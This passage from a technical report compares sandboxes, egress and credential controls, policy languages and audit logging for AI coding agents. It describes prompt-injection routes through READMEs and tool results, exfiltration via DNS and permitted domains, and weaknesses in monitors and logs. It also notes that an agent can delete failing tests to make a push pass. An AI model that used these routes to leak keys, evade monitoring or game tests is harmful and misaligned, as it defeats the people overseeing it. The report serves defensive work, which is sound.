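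Claims are limited by design. According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* reference page, a claim must name a pool and has no field for the image or the isolation level. A claim can ask for extra environment variables or storage, but templates block both by default. This division of labour is good for containment because a security team can write the template, and an application that only has permission to make claims can't weaken it.

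A sandbox created from a template also gets two protective defaults. The controller leaves out the token that a Pod would otherwise have for accessing the Kubernetes API, and it applies a network rule that blocks the cluster's internal addresses and the metadata server, from which a process on a cloud machine can often obtain credentials. The project calls this rule strict, although it leaves the whole public internet open. A Sandbox created directly gets neither default and has no field for network rules.

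Warm pools can also keep supplying weakly isolated sandboxes after the security team has corrected the template. Under the default update strategy, the controller leaves sandboxes already waiting in the pool unchanged, so the next claim can still receive one built from the old template. The team has to delete those sandboxes by hand or choose the `Recreate` strategy, which replaces unclaimed ones at once. Neither strategy changes a sandbox that an agent has already claimed.

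None of these resources has a field for running a command. Kubernetes manages the sandbox's life cycle, while commands and files go through a server inside the container. In a small example, Agent Sandbox's *Python Runtime Sandbox*, the server accepts a command at an `/execute` address and returns the output, errors and exit code. A demonstration for Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE, reimplements that server in Go. As gke-demos' *How it works* explains, the new server keeps the same request and response formats so that the project's Go client can still write, run, read and list. The project now publishes a versioned contract for this inner server. A Sandbox built from an image without such a server is still valid, but the client library can't run commands or access files in it.

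### One valid request, several isolation levels

The project's quick-start example requests a Sandbox with a name and one container image. The version below adds a line.

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: npm-job
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor   # not in the quick start
      containers:
      - name: work
        image: example/node-tools
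```

The field `runtimeClassName` refers to a RuntimeClass, an entry in which the cluster's administrator has matched a name to the software that starts the containers. If the name is matched to gVisor, gVisor's user-space kernel sits between `npm install` and the host. Kata Containers would instead run the command in a small virtual machine.

Without the line, the cluster uses its default, which is normally a plain container that shares the host's kernel. An administrator can change that default or have the cluster add the line automatically. The same quick-start request can therefore produce a plain container on one cluster and a gVisor or Kata sandbox on another. Either way, the request is valid, it creates an object of kind `Sandbox`, and `npm install` prints the same output.

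Leaving the RuntimeClass out of a request is also riskier than naming one the cluster lacks. Kubernetes doesn't run a Pod that names a missing RuntimeClass, so the developer finds out, but a developer who names none gets no warning that the isolation is weaker than expected. The names are only local labels, so one administrator's `gvisor` could point to different software from another's.

The `podTemplate` field accepts a complete Pod description, and Kubernetes allows a Pod to run with elevated privileges or mount folders from the host. Unless the cluster has separate rules against this, a user can create a Sandbox object whose container controls its host.

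This flexibility is intentional. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) presented the project as a standard that supports several isolation backends so that developers can choose the trade-off between security and performance. That is sensible for an orchestration tool, because clusters differ and not every workload is hostile. But an interface that leaves the choice open can't guarantee a minimum level of isolation. A buyer who needs that guarantee would have to require a named RuntimeClass, specify which software must implement it, and check the running Pod.

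### From launch to version 1.0

Google introduced Agent Sandbox in November 2025. The project belongs to SIG Apps, the Kubernetes community's group for running applications. Kuo (2026) formally announced it to that group on 5 February in *Agent Sandbox Subproject & Release v0.1.1*. By then the project had made its first official release, and the second included major changes to make the Python library fully compatible with gVisor. So supporting several isolation levels took some work even after the interface existed.

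In *Agent Sandbox updates* on 1 May, Kuo reported version 0.4.3, with the default network rule and storage for sandboxes made from templates. Version 0.5.0 then replaced the `v1alpha1` interface with `v1beta1`. According to the Agent Sandbox notes for its release candidate, existing objects could not yet be migrated, and users had to install it in a clean environment. Kuo and Justin Santa Barbara's Kubernetes blog post, published by early May, describes claims made against a template, but a `v1beta1` claim must name a warm pool.

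The installation instructions now use version 1.0.2 of the software, but the resources still use interface version `v1beta1`. Under Kubernetes conventions, a beta interface can change incompatibly before it becomes stable, so a supplier who builds to it today may have to rewrite code later.

At least one outside developer has accepted that risk. Cocoonstack says its *sandbox operator* implements the complete interface in both versions, using either microVMs or ordinary Pods. This is the developer's own claim, but a second implementation is better evidence that the specification is usable than anything the original project could publish about itself. Cocoonstack's operator also has the same problem as the quick start, because the same request can produce a sandbox with its own kernel or a shared one.

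Other projects are competing to provide the same layer. According to the personal notes in *OpenSandbox Sandbox Protocol*, OpenSandbox has an open protocol that covers life cycle, commands and egress, and anyone can write a new backend for it. CNCF's *OpenKruise Agents v0.6.0* (2026) describes another system for managing agent sandboxes at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes. Two days after that post, Bradstock's *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (2026) announced version 1.0 of Agent Substrate, which began at Google, and said that it and gVisor were being donated to the same foundation. These projects may complement one another, but for now a supplier looking for the common interface has several to choose from, including two from the same company.

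### Hosted providers and the adapters between them

Companies that rent out sandboxes mostly offer them through a Python or JavaScript library. The basic calls are similar enough to translate from one company's library to another's. To run `npm test`, a developer calls `commands.run` at E2B, `exec` at Modal, `process.exec` at Daytona and `runCommand` at Vercel. Each call returns the command's output and lets the harness check whether the command succeeded.

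Cloudflare's library starts a little differently, with the developer asking for a sandbox by name (*エージェントはサンドボックスGA搭載の個人所有のコンピューターの使用が可能に*, 2026, the Japanese edition of Cloudflare's April announcement of general availability). The caller gets that sandbox if it is already running, and otherwise Cloudflare starts it. An idle sandbox goes to sleep and wakes at the next request. This is convenient for long conversations, but reusing a name can create a security risk. A harness that accidentally used the same name for two customers would put both in the same sandbox, whereas a separate create call could have returned an error.

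Some developers copy an existing interface instead of writing an adapter, and E2B's has become a common choice. Every E2B sandbox contains envd, a program that handles files and processes, and E2B publishes its source. Agent Sandbox's *Envd Sandbox* shows how to run envd on Kubernetes so that a client can make E2B-style requests there. E2B puts envd inside a microVM, but the example runs it in a standard container. The example also runs without authentication unless the developer sets a token, and relies on a network rule to keep other programs in the cluster from reaching it. Scitix's *agent sandbox* advertises an E2B-compatible interface that existing research agents can use unmodified, and lists microVMs as coming soon. In both cases the harness's code is easy to move from E2B, but the sandbox lacks the separate kernel that E2B's microVM provides.

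The Agents SDK uses adapters. Its workspace manifest, which OpenAI added in April 2026, can include files from the developer's machine or from cloud storage at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The developer picks a provider, such as Cloudflare, Vercel, E2B or Modal, or connects another. The manifest specifies the workspace's contents, but the strength of isolation depends on the provider. E2B and Vercel use microVMs, and Modal has built its service on gVisor, so a one-line change of provider can also change the isolation level.

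Hermes gives its users a similar choice of six backends, which range from the user's own shell and Docker to rented sandboxes at Modal and Daytona. Inspect has a very small common interface. A provider has to run commands, read and write files, and set up and clean up around each test. Inspect's built-in Docker provider starts containers, and another provider runs the same calls directly on the evaluator's machine, which is only safe if that machine is itself a sandbox. The small interface suits evaluations, which start from a clean state each time and rarely need to pause. A researcher who repeats a published evaluation with a different provider can get the same score under much weaker containment.

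A pluggable backend is only useful if someone supplies an implementation. McGinley (2026) explains in *RFC*, a design note on running OpenHands on Kubernetes, that OpenHands used to create Pods directly. If its process restarted, the old sandboxes kept running with nothing managing them. The newer OpenHands server passes this work to an external service over HTTP, but in February 2026 the only official Kubernetes version of that service was a paid product. McGinley proposed connecting OpenHands to Agent Sandbox instead, and later replaced the note with another design.

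Docker comes closest to providing the same protection through the same interface wherever an agent runs. Its sandboxes on a laptop and in its cloud accept the same commands and use the same microVM isolation and policies, according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026). That article closely follows Docker's announcement and cites no independent test. If it is accurate, customers can move an agent between a laptop and Docker's cloud without changing how well it is confined, but only if they stay with Docker.

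### Which operations carry over

Pausing is the clearest example of one word describing different behaviors. The Kubernetes post says that idle environments can resume exactly where they left off. In `v1beta1`, however, suspending a Sandbox deletes its Pod and keeps only the volumes. On resuming, the controller creates a new Pod from the current description and reattaches the volumes, so the development server from the earlier example is no longer running. If someone has edited the description in the meantime, the sandbox can resume with a different isolation level.

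Saving memory as well requires an additional feature, such as Google Cloud's Pod Snapshots, which checkpoint and restore a running Pod but work only on GKE. Agent Sandbox's Python library can suspend and resume through Pod Snapshots, so this open-source project has two kinds of pause, one of which works with only one cloud provider.

Providers also use "snapshot" to mean different things. At Modal, a snapshot can capture the files of a running sandbox, while at Daytona it is a prepared image from which new sandboxes start. An adapter that matched the two features by name would give an agent a clean environment instead of restoring its files.

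The `Retain` policy has different effects on a Sandbox and a SandboxClaim, so someone who has to show that a customer's data is gone can't rely on the policy's name. When a Sandbox reaches its shutdown time, `Retain`, the default, removes the Pod but keeps the Sandbox object and its volumes. When a SandboxClaim with a `Retain` policy expires, the controller deletes the underlying Sandbox and the volumes it owns.

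| Operation | What is common | What differs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | A call or request starts the sandbox | Agent Sandbox takes an image or a pool, Cloudflare a name; the isolation level may go unstated | The request can; the isolation level does not |
| Run a command | Output and an exit code | Method names, live terminals, streaming | Yes, through an adapter |
| Move files | Reading and writing by path | Cloud storage, watching for changes | Mostly, through an adapter |
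| Pause and resume | An idle sandbox stops running | Disk only, or disk and memory | Saved files usually; running programs often not |
| Snapshot | Little beyond the word | Saved session, saved files or prepared image | No |
| Destroy | The processes stop | Whether volumes and saved copies remain | For processes, yes; for data, only after checking |

The operations an agent uses most carry over between suppliers, so a short job that creates a sandbox, runs some commands and discards everything can already be moved with modest effort. Agents that work for days are much harder to move because they depend on pausing and snapshots.

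### What MCP covers

MCP is already a common interface, and Barbaste and colleagues found it in eight of the eleven agents they studied. An MCP client requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, a description for the model and the inputs the tool accepts. To use a tool, the client sends the name and the inputs, and the server returns a result. A developer can therefore write a tool once and connect it to many agents.

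MCP doesn't govern what happens between a tool call and its result. Two servers might both offer a tool called `run_tests`. One starts a microVM, copies the project in and runs the tests there. The other runs them on the developer's laptop with all of the developer's permissions, so a malicious test can read the keys in `~/.ssh` and send them to someone else. Both servers follow MCP, and they can publish identical descriptions and return identical results. A server can mark a tool as read-only, but the mark is a hint from the server's author that the protocol doesn't enforce.

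The server therefore has to be confined where it runs. A local server is an ordinary process, so a developer can sandbox it like any other program. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, so the developer's sandbox can only allow or block the connection to it. Anthropic points out that users can read a local tool's code and pin its version, while the operator of a remote tool can change what it does after users have approved it. Anthropic advises using fake data first when trying remote tools that are not in its reviewed directory.

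Sandboxing the server doesn't make its results safe to read. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still return a README with hidden instructions. The agent may then do what the attacker wants through valid calls to a different tool. The damage depends on what the agent's other tools are allowed to do, so Anthropic would deploy an agent far more widely if it could only read a database than if it could write to it.

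## Setting the rules for files, network and credentials

A sandbox needs rules for which folders the agent can change, which addresses it can contact and which keys it can use. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, proposes three mandatory controls and six recommended ones as a starting point in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The team's main concern is prompt injection through material the agent reads while working, such as a pull request, a project's history or an MCP server's reply.

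### The mandatory controls

Limits on outgoing traffic stop an injected command from opening a remote shell, which an attacker could use to explore the developer's machine, and stop the agent from sending out source code or keys. NVIDIA would also restrict which servers the sandbox can use to look up domain names. A lookup can carry data because whoever runs a domain's name server sees the names requested under that domain, and a program can encode a password in one of those names.

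Banning writes outside the workspace, the folder the agent is working on, protects files that take effect later, outside the sandbox. The shell runs `~/.zshrc` each time the user opens a terminal, so a line added there would run with all of the user's permissions. A changed address in `~/.gitconfig` can redirect data to an attacker, and a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` can run in place of the real one. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce this ban. For the most sensitive paths, it also wants a company-wide denylist that no user can override.

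Anthropic warns that a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) in an allowed folder could lead out of that folder, so Cowork has to resolve links before it checks a path. An attacker may also swap a file after the check but before the file is used. Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), an AWS program that runs scripts under a policy, reduces that risk by referring to files through the handle the operating system returns on opening them, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026).

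The remaining mandatory control bans writes to the agent's own configuration, even inside the workspace. Hooks and the commands that start local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can run code without restrictions. An attacker who changes an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` gains lasting influence over the agent, and a malicious hook that reaches a shared repository affects everyone who clones it. Under NVIDIA's rule, which is the strictest, the agent must not be able to change these files even with the user's approval, and users must make any changes by hand.

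This ban doesn't cover configuration that arrives with the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a cloned project's settings, including a hook, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The agent had written nothing, so a ban on its writes would not have helped. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

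NVIDIA's six recommended controls include blocking reads outside the workspace, giving the sandbox its own kernel and keeping secrets away from the agent. NVIDIA treats the read limit as optional, as do OpenAI in Codex and Anthropic in Claude Code. Without that limit, a single mistake in the egress policy can leak the keys in `~/.ssh`.

To combine these rules, NVIDIA suggests four tiers:

1. A company denylist blocks critical files whatever the user says.
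2. The agent reads and writes freely in the workspace, except for configuration files.
3. An allowlist covers particular needs, such as reading one named SSH key.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves it.

NVIDIA requires a separate approval for each action at the last tier, so an attacker can't use the approval of a harmless request to carry out later actions. This produces more prompts and risks approval fatigue, so the scheme depends on the third tier being complete enough to keep prompts rare.

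### What permission to use a domain includes

A proxy usually enforces egress rules. The sandbox has no other route to the network, so a program connecting to `registry.npmjs.org` has to go through the proxy, which checks the name against the allowlist. Most traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read the destination but not the request. To read the request, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which breaks some programs, such as those that identify themselves with their own certificate.

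A rule that checks only the destination is weak mainly because one domain can offer many functions. A developer who allows GitHub so that the agent can download a library may also have allowed it to upload files to somebody else's repository. Anthropic used to think of Cowork's allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but now describes it as a "capability grant", since an attacker can try to use every function of every permitted domain.

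Anthropic changed its view after Cowork leaked a user's files through Anthropic's own service. The proxy hadn't checked whose account the request used. It now does this by requiring the session token issued to the virtual machine. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses for the agent. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

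This repair was fairly easy for Anthropic, which runs both the sandbox and the service. A company whose agents use someone else's service may have no session token to check, but it can still limit which functions the agents use, for example by allowing downloads and blocking uploads. This protection is weaker if the attacker can see which addresses the agent requests, because even a download request can carry data in its address.

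In the phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud keys. Anthropic says an egress rule could have blocked the upload and a file rule could have prevented access to `~/.aws`.

Anthropic presents these controls as the only defence that works in such a case, but it doesn't describe a product change like the one for Cowork. Claude Code's optional sandbox would still allow the read by default, and would leave approval of the new domain to the same employee who had just trusted the prompt. A company denylist of the kind NVIDIA recommends fits this case better, because the employee can't approve an exception to it.

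### Credential proxies

In an example from Cloudflare, an agent needs code from a private server and sends a request with no key. The credential proxy recognizes the server's name and adds the key to the request's headers. The developer writes this step as a short function, so it can also depend on which agent sent the request.

Other tools give the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source program for running agents in sandboxes, the placeholder names the key the agent wants to use. A supervising process substitutes the real value only after checking that the agent may contact the destination and use that key, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*. Strands Box handles ordinary keys similarly, but its network gateway itself signs requests to AWS, as Help Net Security reports. AWS requests carry a signature calculated from the secret key, not the key itself,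 so the gateway would have no placeholder to replace.

For services that expect the key in an unusual place, OpenShell can also replace placeholders in the body of a request or in the text messages of a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for two-way traffic. Both features are off by default, and NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* gives a limit of 256 KiB for the body. A developer whose program can't work within these limits may be tempted to give the agent the real key instead of a placeholder.

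A proxy can stop an agent from stealing a key but not from misusing it. If the proxy adds a GitHub key to every GitHub request, an agent that can't read the key can still delete a repository. The key's permissions and the egress rules matter as much as they would without a proxy. Cowork limits the damage by keeping the user's credentials in the host's keychain and giving the virtual machine a token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out.

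Recent tools probably agree most closely on keeping secrets away from the agent, although NVIDIA only recommends it. Cloudflare, OpenShell, Strands Box and Cowork all do it in some form. AWS's Strands Shell, a separate tool from Strands Box, also adds credentials to particular requests (Strands Agents, *Configuring Strands Shell*). These measures don't protect keys that a developer has left in a file the agent can read.

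### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Most policies evaluate each action separately. Brooker (2026) gives an example rule in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, that lets a customer-service agent issue a refund if the amount is below 500. The model proposes the refund, and a gateway outside the model checks it against the rule. The gateway would block a refund of 600 whatever the agent says, but it would allow a hundred refunds of 499 because each is below the limit.

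AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, in 2026 to handle such cases. Its rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls, so they can require approval before an action, limit how often it happens or keep a running total. AWS's hosted policy service already supports Dogwood, but its reference interpreter isn't ready for production use, according to Wiggers, in *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*.

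Strands Box applies Dogwood on a developer's own machine. It confines the agent with Seatbelt and sends its actions through four checkpoints: a shell interpreter for commands, a Python interpreter for Python code, a broker for calls to MCP servers, and a gateway for network traffic. Each checkpoint checks actions against a local Dogwood engine, which refuses anything that no rule permits. Help Net Security quotes Brooker as saying that Seatbelt is there to make sure "the policy layer is the only way out of the box".

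The checkpoints write to a shared history, which lets one rule connect actions in different tools. For example, a rule can block outgoing requests once the agent has read a file of customer data. With separate histories, an agent could read the file in Python and send it with a shell command, and neither checkpoint would detect the connection. Brooker also suggests capping spending on a payments service at $100 a day. In an AWS demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell it has to wait.

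This flexibility depends on the complex code that Brooker warned about, including the interpreters and the parts that intercept network protocols. AWS wrote them in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and has tested them with many malformed inputs. His warning still matters because Strands Box is newer than the Anthropic proxy that failed and has more that could go wrong.

Rex can be simpler because it supports a narrower kind of work. Its scripts use Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the operating system, and Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy before making the system call. That suits an agent that reads logs and restarts services, the uses Help Net Security mentions, but a coding agent couldn't use it to run `npm install`.

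Dogwood policies are also hard to read and write, as Brooker acknowledges, though he says leading coding agents write them well. A user who relies on those agents has to check rules written by the kind of program the rules are meant to confine. Strands Box is still a developer preview that runs only on Macs with Apple chips, so little is known about how well users cope with these policies.

### OpenShell and Sentry

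NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which agents bypassed application-layer controls. The platform combines OpenShell with Sentry, a monitor that runs on separate hardware. NVIDIA says customers can adopt the parts they need.

In OpenShell, a gateway manages the sandboxes and a supervisor in each one starts the agent as a restricted process. The supervisor uses Landlock and seccomp to limit which files the agent can access and which system calls it can make, and it routes network traffic through a policy proxy. OpenShell can create its sandboxes with Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a virtual machine. NVIDIA says the supervisor behaves consistently across all four, but the same policy can run on a shared kernel in one deployment and a separate kernel in another.

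An operator can change network rules while the agent is running, but has to recreate the sandbox to change file rules. Each network rule in NVIDIA's schema lists the allowed destinations and the programs that may reach them. For ordinary web traffic, a rule can also specify the kind of request and the path, so a policy could allow Anthropic's model service but refuse file uploads to the same domain. This partly solves the problem of domains that offer more than the agent needs. The schema has no field for the account a key belongs to, so it can't directly express the check that fixed Cowork.

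Two settings can weaken an OpenShell policy that looks strict. With `enforcement: audit`, the proxy records a forbidden request but lets it through. With the default Landlock setting, `best_effort`, OpenShell logs a warning and continues if the kernel doesn't support Landlock. With `hard_requirement`, startup fails instead. NVIDIA considers the default suitable for most deployments because it tolerates folders that some images lack. For anyone who relies on the file rules, `hard_requirement` with a corrected folder list is probably the better choice.

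OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within the operator's limits. If they don't, it gives an example of an action that exceeds those limits. This could help with a long policy in which two rules are reasonable separately but allow too much together. The proof only covers permissions that the prover models, so it could still miss an unknown upload function on an allowed domain.

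The supervisor runs in the same sandbox as the agent. If that sandbox is a container, a kernel exploit could defeat both the agent's restrictions and the process that enforces them. Sentry is meant to stay out of reach of such an exploit because it runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4 data processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic. NVIDIA says that Sentry inspects the agent's requests and responses and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that few details are available about how this works, and that Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's own servers. OpenShell runs on ordinary processors and has a permissive open-source licence, so most developers are likely to get its rules without Sentry's monitoring.

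NVIDIA says more than 100 organizations are "working with" the platform's technologies, but their involvement varies widely. SAP is building OpenShell into one of its products and contributing engineering work. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, where a team can approve an agent's requests for more permissions. SpaceXAI uses the platform for its Cursor coding agents and Grok models, and Anthropic has integrated its hosted agents with OpenShell and BlueField. NVIDIA lists many others without describing their involvement.

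NVIDIA's announcement sets no minimum policy, test or deadline that all participants have accepted. TechRadar's *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* therefore goes further than the announcement supports when it reports that more than 100 customers have agreed to work with the platform's principles. HotHardware points out that Google, OpenAI, Meta, AMD and Intel are missing from the list of participants. SAP and NVIDIA say they are working on interoperability standards through the Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation group. That work could eventually lead to a shared obligation, but for now the participants mostly share software.

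### One rule set in four formats

Suppose a company wants an agent to edit only the repository `acme/shop`, download packages only from the public npm registry, and push its changes to GitHub only after the tests pass.

Barbaste and colleagues find three layers of safety in Codex: policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and the operating system's sandbox. As of early 2026, a user could set the sandbox to `workspace-write`, which limits edits to the project. The basic network setting only turned access on or off. Without a separate proxy to restrict access, a user who wanted packages from one registry had to approve each download or open the whole internet. A command rule could make Codex ask before running any command that began with `git push`, but it couldn't require the tests to pass first, so the person or model reviewing the request had to check. OpenAI revises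 these settings often, and newer versions may allow finer network rules.

Gemini CLI's policy files had a similar limit in early 2026. A rule matched the name of a tool or the start of a command and allowed it, refused it or asked the user. The user chose the sandbox separately and had to use a proxy to set a rule for a single registry. Neither format could make permission to push depend on an earlier test run. Both programs support hooks, so a developer could write a script that runs the tests and blocks the push if they fail, but the condition would then be in the script, not the policy. A hook that looks for the text `git push` could also miss a push made from inside another program.

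OpenShell can describe the network part much more precisely. This fragment follows its schema:

```yaml
network_policies:
  packages:
    endpoints:
    - host: registry.npmjs.org
      port: 443
      protocol: rest
      enforcement: enforce
      access: read-only        # download, not publish
      allow_encoded_slash: true
    binaries:
    - path: /usr/bin/npm
    - path: /usr/bin/node
  repository:
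    endpoints:
    - host: github.com
      port: 443
      protocol: rest
      enforcement: enforce
      rules:
      - allow: {method: GET, path: "/acme/shop.git/info/refs*"}
      - allow: {method: POST, path: "/acme/shop.git/git-upload-pack"}   # fetch
      - allow: {method: POST, path: "/acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack"}  # push
    binaries:
    - path: /usr/bin/git
    - path: /usr/lib/git-core/*
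```

The agent can download but not publish packages, and it can push to `acme/shop` but not to an attacker's repository. The entry for `node` also gives any JavaScript program the agent runs the same access to the registry as npm.

OpenShell's file rules are less precise. They list readable and writable paths, but not exceptions inside a writable folder. A user who makes the whole repository writable therefore has no obvious way to protect the hooks and agent settings inside it, although NVIDIA's own red team calls that protection mandatory. The user could list the writable subfolders one by one, but git has to write to its own folder, which contains hooks.

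The schema has no conditions based on earlier events either, so the policy can limit where the agent pushes but can't require the tests to pass first. Another edition of NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* adds `network_middlewares`, which attach extra processing to chosen destinations. A developer might be able to write one that stores test results, but the rule would then depend on custom code, as it does with hooks.

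Strands Box is the only one of the four designed to express the whole rule set. Its operating-system rules can limit the agent to the repository, its gateway can restrict traffic to the registry and GitHub, and a Dogwood rule can allow `git push` only after a successful test run. The Dogwood rule should require a successful run after the last edit. If it only checks whether the tests have ever passed, the agent can pass them, break the code and then push.

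That requires the time of the last edit, but Strands Box's history leaves out files that the user grants directly in the configuration file, `box.toml`. Help Net Security explains that a user who wants a rule to cover a file must not grant it directly, and must instead make the agent reach it through the interpreters. A user who grants the repository directly, which is the simplest setup, can't write the stronger version of the rule.

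| Rule | Codex, early 2026 | Gemini CLI, early 2026 | OpenShell | Strands Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one repository | Yes | Yes, with a sandbox switched on | Yes, but with no exceptions inside a writable folder | Yes |
| Packages from one registry | Needs approvals or a proxy | Needs a proxy | Yes, downloads only | Yes |
| Push only after tests pass | Can ask for approval | Can ask for approval | Can limit the destination only | Yes, if edits go through the checkpoints |

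No format can ensure that the tests are meaningful, because an agent that may edit the whole repository can delete a failing test or replace the test command with one that always succeeds. A company can get a firmer guarantee by having GitHub block changes to a protected branch until automated tests have passed on a separate machine. The OpenShell fragment works well with this setup because it gives the agent no way to turn off the protection, but someone still has to review changes to the tests.

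### Agreement on controls, disagreement on language

The makers of these sandboxes broadly agree on limiting writes to a working folder, blocking network access until someone allows it and, increasingly, keeping real keys outside the sandbox. They agree less on the details. Codex protects some settings folders inside the project, while OpenShell's schema has no clear way to do so. OpenShell makes unlisted files unreadable when Landlock is working, but Codex and Claude Code leave most of the disk readable. Some agents, such as Aider and Pi, have no sandbox at all.

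The tools show no comparable agreement on a policy language, even within one company. AWS uses Cedar in Rex, both Dogwood and `box.toml` in Strands Box, and another configuration format in Strands Shell. Some of this variety is reasonable, since a list of folders doesn't need a language that can express rules about time. But a security team can't load a policy it has reviewed for one AWS tool into another.

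TanStack, a maker of open-source software for web developers, tries to make one policy work across different agents by using adapters. A developer writes a policy that allows, refuses or asks about certain commands and capabilities, and an adapter for each agent translates it into that agent's own permission system. This saves work for simple rules such as refusing `sudo`. But an adapter can't add a feature that the agent lacks, so it can't accurately translate a rule about earlier test runs for an agent that keeps no history. Rejecting the policy would be safer than dropping the rule, which would leave the developer with less protection than the policy describes.

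Barbaste and colleagues found that between April and July 2026 coding agents moved some of their behaviour rules from prompts into configuration. That gives a shared language more to build on. Simple file and network rules could probably get a common format soon, because the tools already define writable folders and permitted hosts in similar ways. Rules about sequences of events will take longer. Two tools would first need the same definitions of an edit and a passed test, and checkpoints that can detect the same events.

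## Recording what the agent did for audit

Even a well-written policy can fail, and then somebody has to work out what the agent did. Suppose a company learns that a stranger is using one of its cloud keys, and that a coding agent was running on the key owner's laptop that morning. An investigator has to find out whether the agent leaked the key, and if so, how.

### What the records have to contain

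An investigator needs the versions of the model and the harness, because a flaw may exist in only one release. The records should also include the policy in force, the isolation level and confirmation that the sandbox started, since some tools keep running if the sandbox fails to start.

The log should record the arguments and result of every tool call. For each network request, it should record the account used as well as the destination. In the Cowork leak, a list of destinations would have shown only traffic to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork also produces in normal use. The log should identify each credential used without containing the credential itself.

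A record of an approval is of little use without the exact text the person approved, because someone who agreed to `npm test` didn't knowingly agree to everything its scripts went on to do. Refused actions belong in the log too, because a burst of refusals can be an early sign of a hijacked agent, and a refusal shows that a rule was working.

The Frontier Model Forum advises deployers to keep audit logs that support incident investigation, though only "where appropriate".

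### Requests and effects

The Frontier Model Forum points out that the harness is a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. Some harnesses also can't work without the log. Barbaste and colleagues describe OpenHands as built on a persistent event log, so an action missing from the log would probably also be missing from the agent's conversation.

A harness log mainly lists what the agent asked for. When the agent runs `npm test`, the harness can record the command, its output and whether it succeeded. But the command may start dozens of other processes. If one of them reads `~/.aws/credentials` and sends the contents somewhere, the log may show only that the tests passed.

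To learn what happened, an investigator needs records from components that the agent's commands can't alter. The host's operating system can record processes and files, an egress proxy can record connections, and a service such as AWS can record when and from where someone used a key. But these records may not show which tool call led to an event, such as an upload that a proxy logged at 10:02.

A shared identifier can connect the two kinds of record. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can put a trace identifier in the environment of each shell command and in its requests to remote MCP servers. Cooperating programs can then attach their own records to the right tool call. If a malicious script leaves the identifier out, the investigator has to compare timestamps.

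Anthropic argues that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call and no sign of the attack. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model. That is a good reason for live inspection, but the claim about logs is true only if they leave out tool results. If the attack came from a README and the log kept its text, an investigator could find the hidden instructions there.

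### When isolation hides the agent

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops to monitor processes, files and connections and raise an alert when something looks wrong. EDR software can observe each command a restricted process runs, because those commands are ordinary processes on the host, but it can't observe what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine.

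Anthropic's remedy is to export event logs, though it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring because administrators retrieve the logs after the fact. The delay may be short in practice, since Cowork's setup guide describes an exporter that sends events to an address the administrator has entered. The loss of independent observation matters more. EDR software makes its own record of each process, whereas Cowork's events are the product's own record of its tool calls, so they would not include a hidden process that a script starts inside the virtual machine.

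The guide also places the exporter inside the virtual machine, though this may describe the design before Anthropic moved the harness out. If the exporter is still there, code that took over the virtual machine could stop or forge the events. If the administrator forgets to add the log server's domain to the egress allowlist, Cowork silently drops the traffic, so a company could believe it is keeping logs when it has none.

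Recording at the boundary of the virtual machine seems better than putting a security sensor inside the guest, which would place privileged software within the agent's reach. Whatever the guest's code reads from the host or sends to the network has to cross a shared folder or a virtual network connection, where a component on the host can log it. Activity that stays inside the guest would go unrecorded, but it can do less harm. NVIDIA's Sentry moves monitoring even further from the agent, onto separate hardware.

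### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its basic record is a trace, which follows one job from start to finish. A trace consists of spans, and each span covers one operation, with a start time, an end time, a link to the span that caused it and a set of named attributes. Repairing a failing test might produce this trace:

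```
invoke_agent                 the whole job
├── chat                     the model requests a test run
├── execute_tool shell       npm test
├── chat                     the model proposes an edit
├── execute_tool edit        src/date.js
└── chat                     the model reports back
```

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI define these operation names and their attributes. For the job as a whole, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes for the agent's version, a conversation identifier, the model requested and the model that answered. The two models can differ, for example when a supplier maps a general model name to a dated release.

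The span for a tool call records less. An April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation on every such span, plus an error type if the call fails. It recommends including the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and the result are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. A harness can therefore follow the convention and record only that the agent used a tool called `shell` for two seconds.

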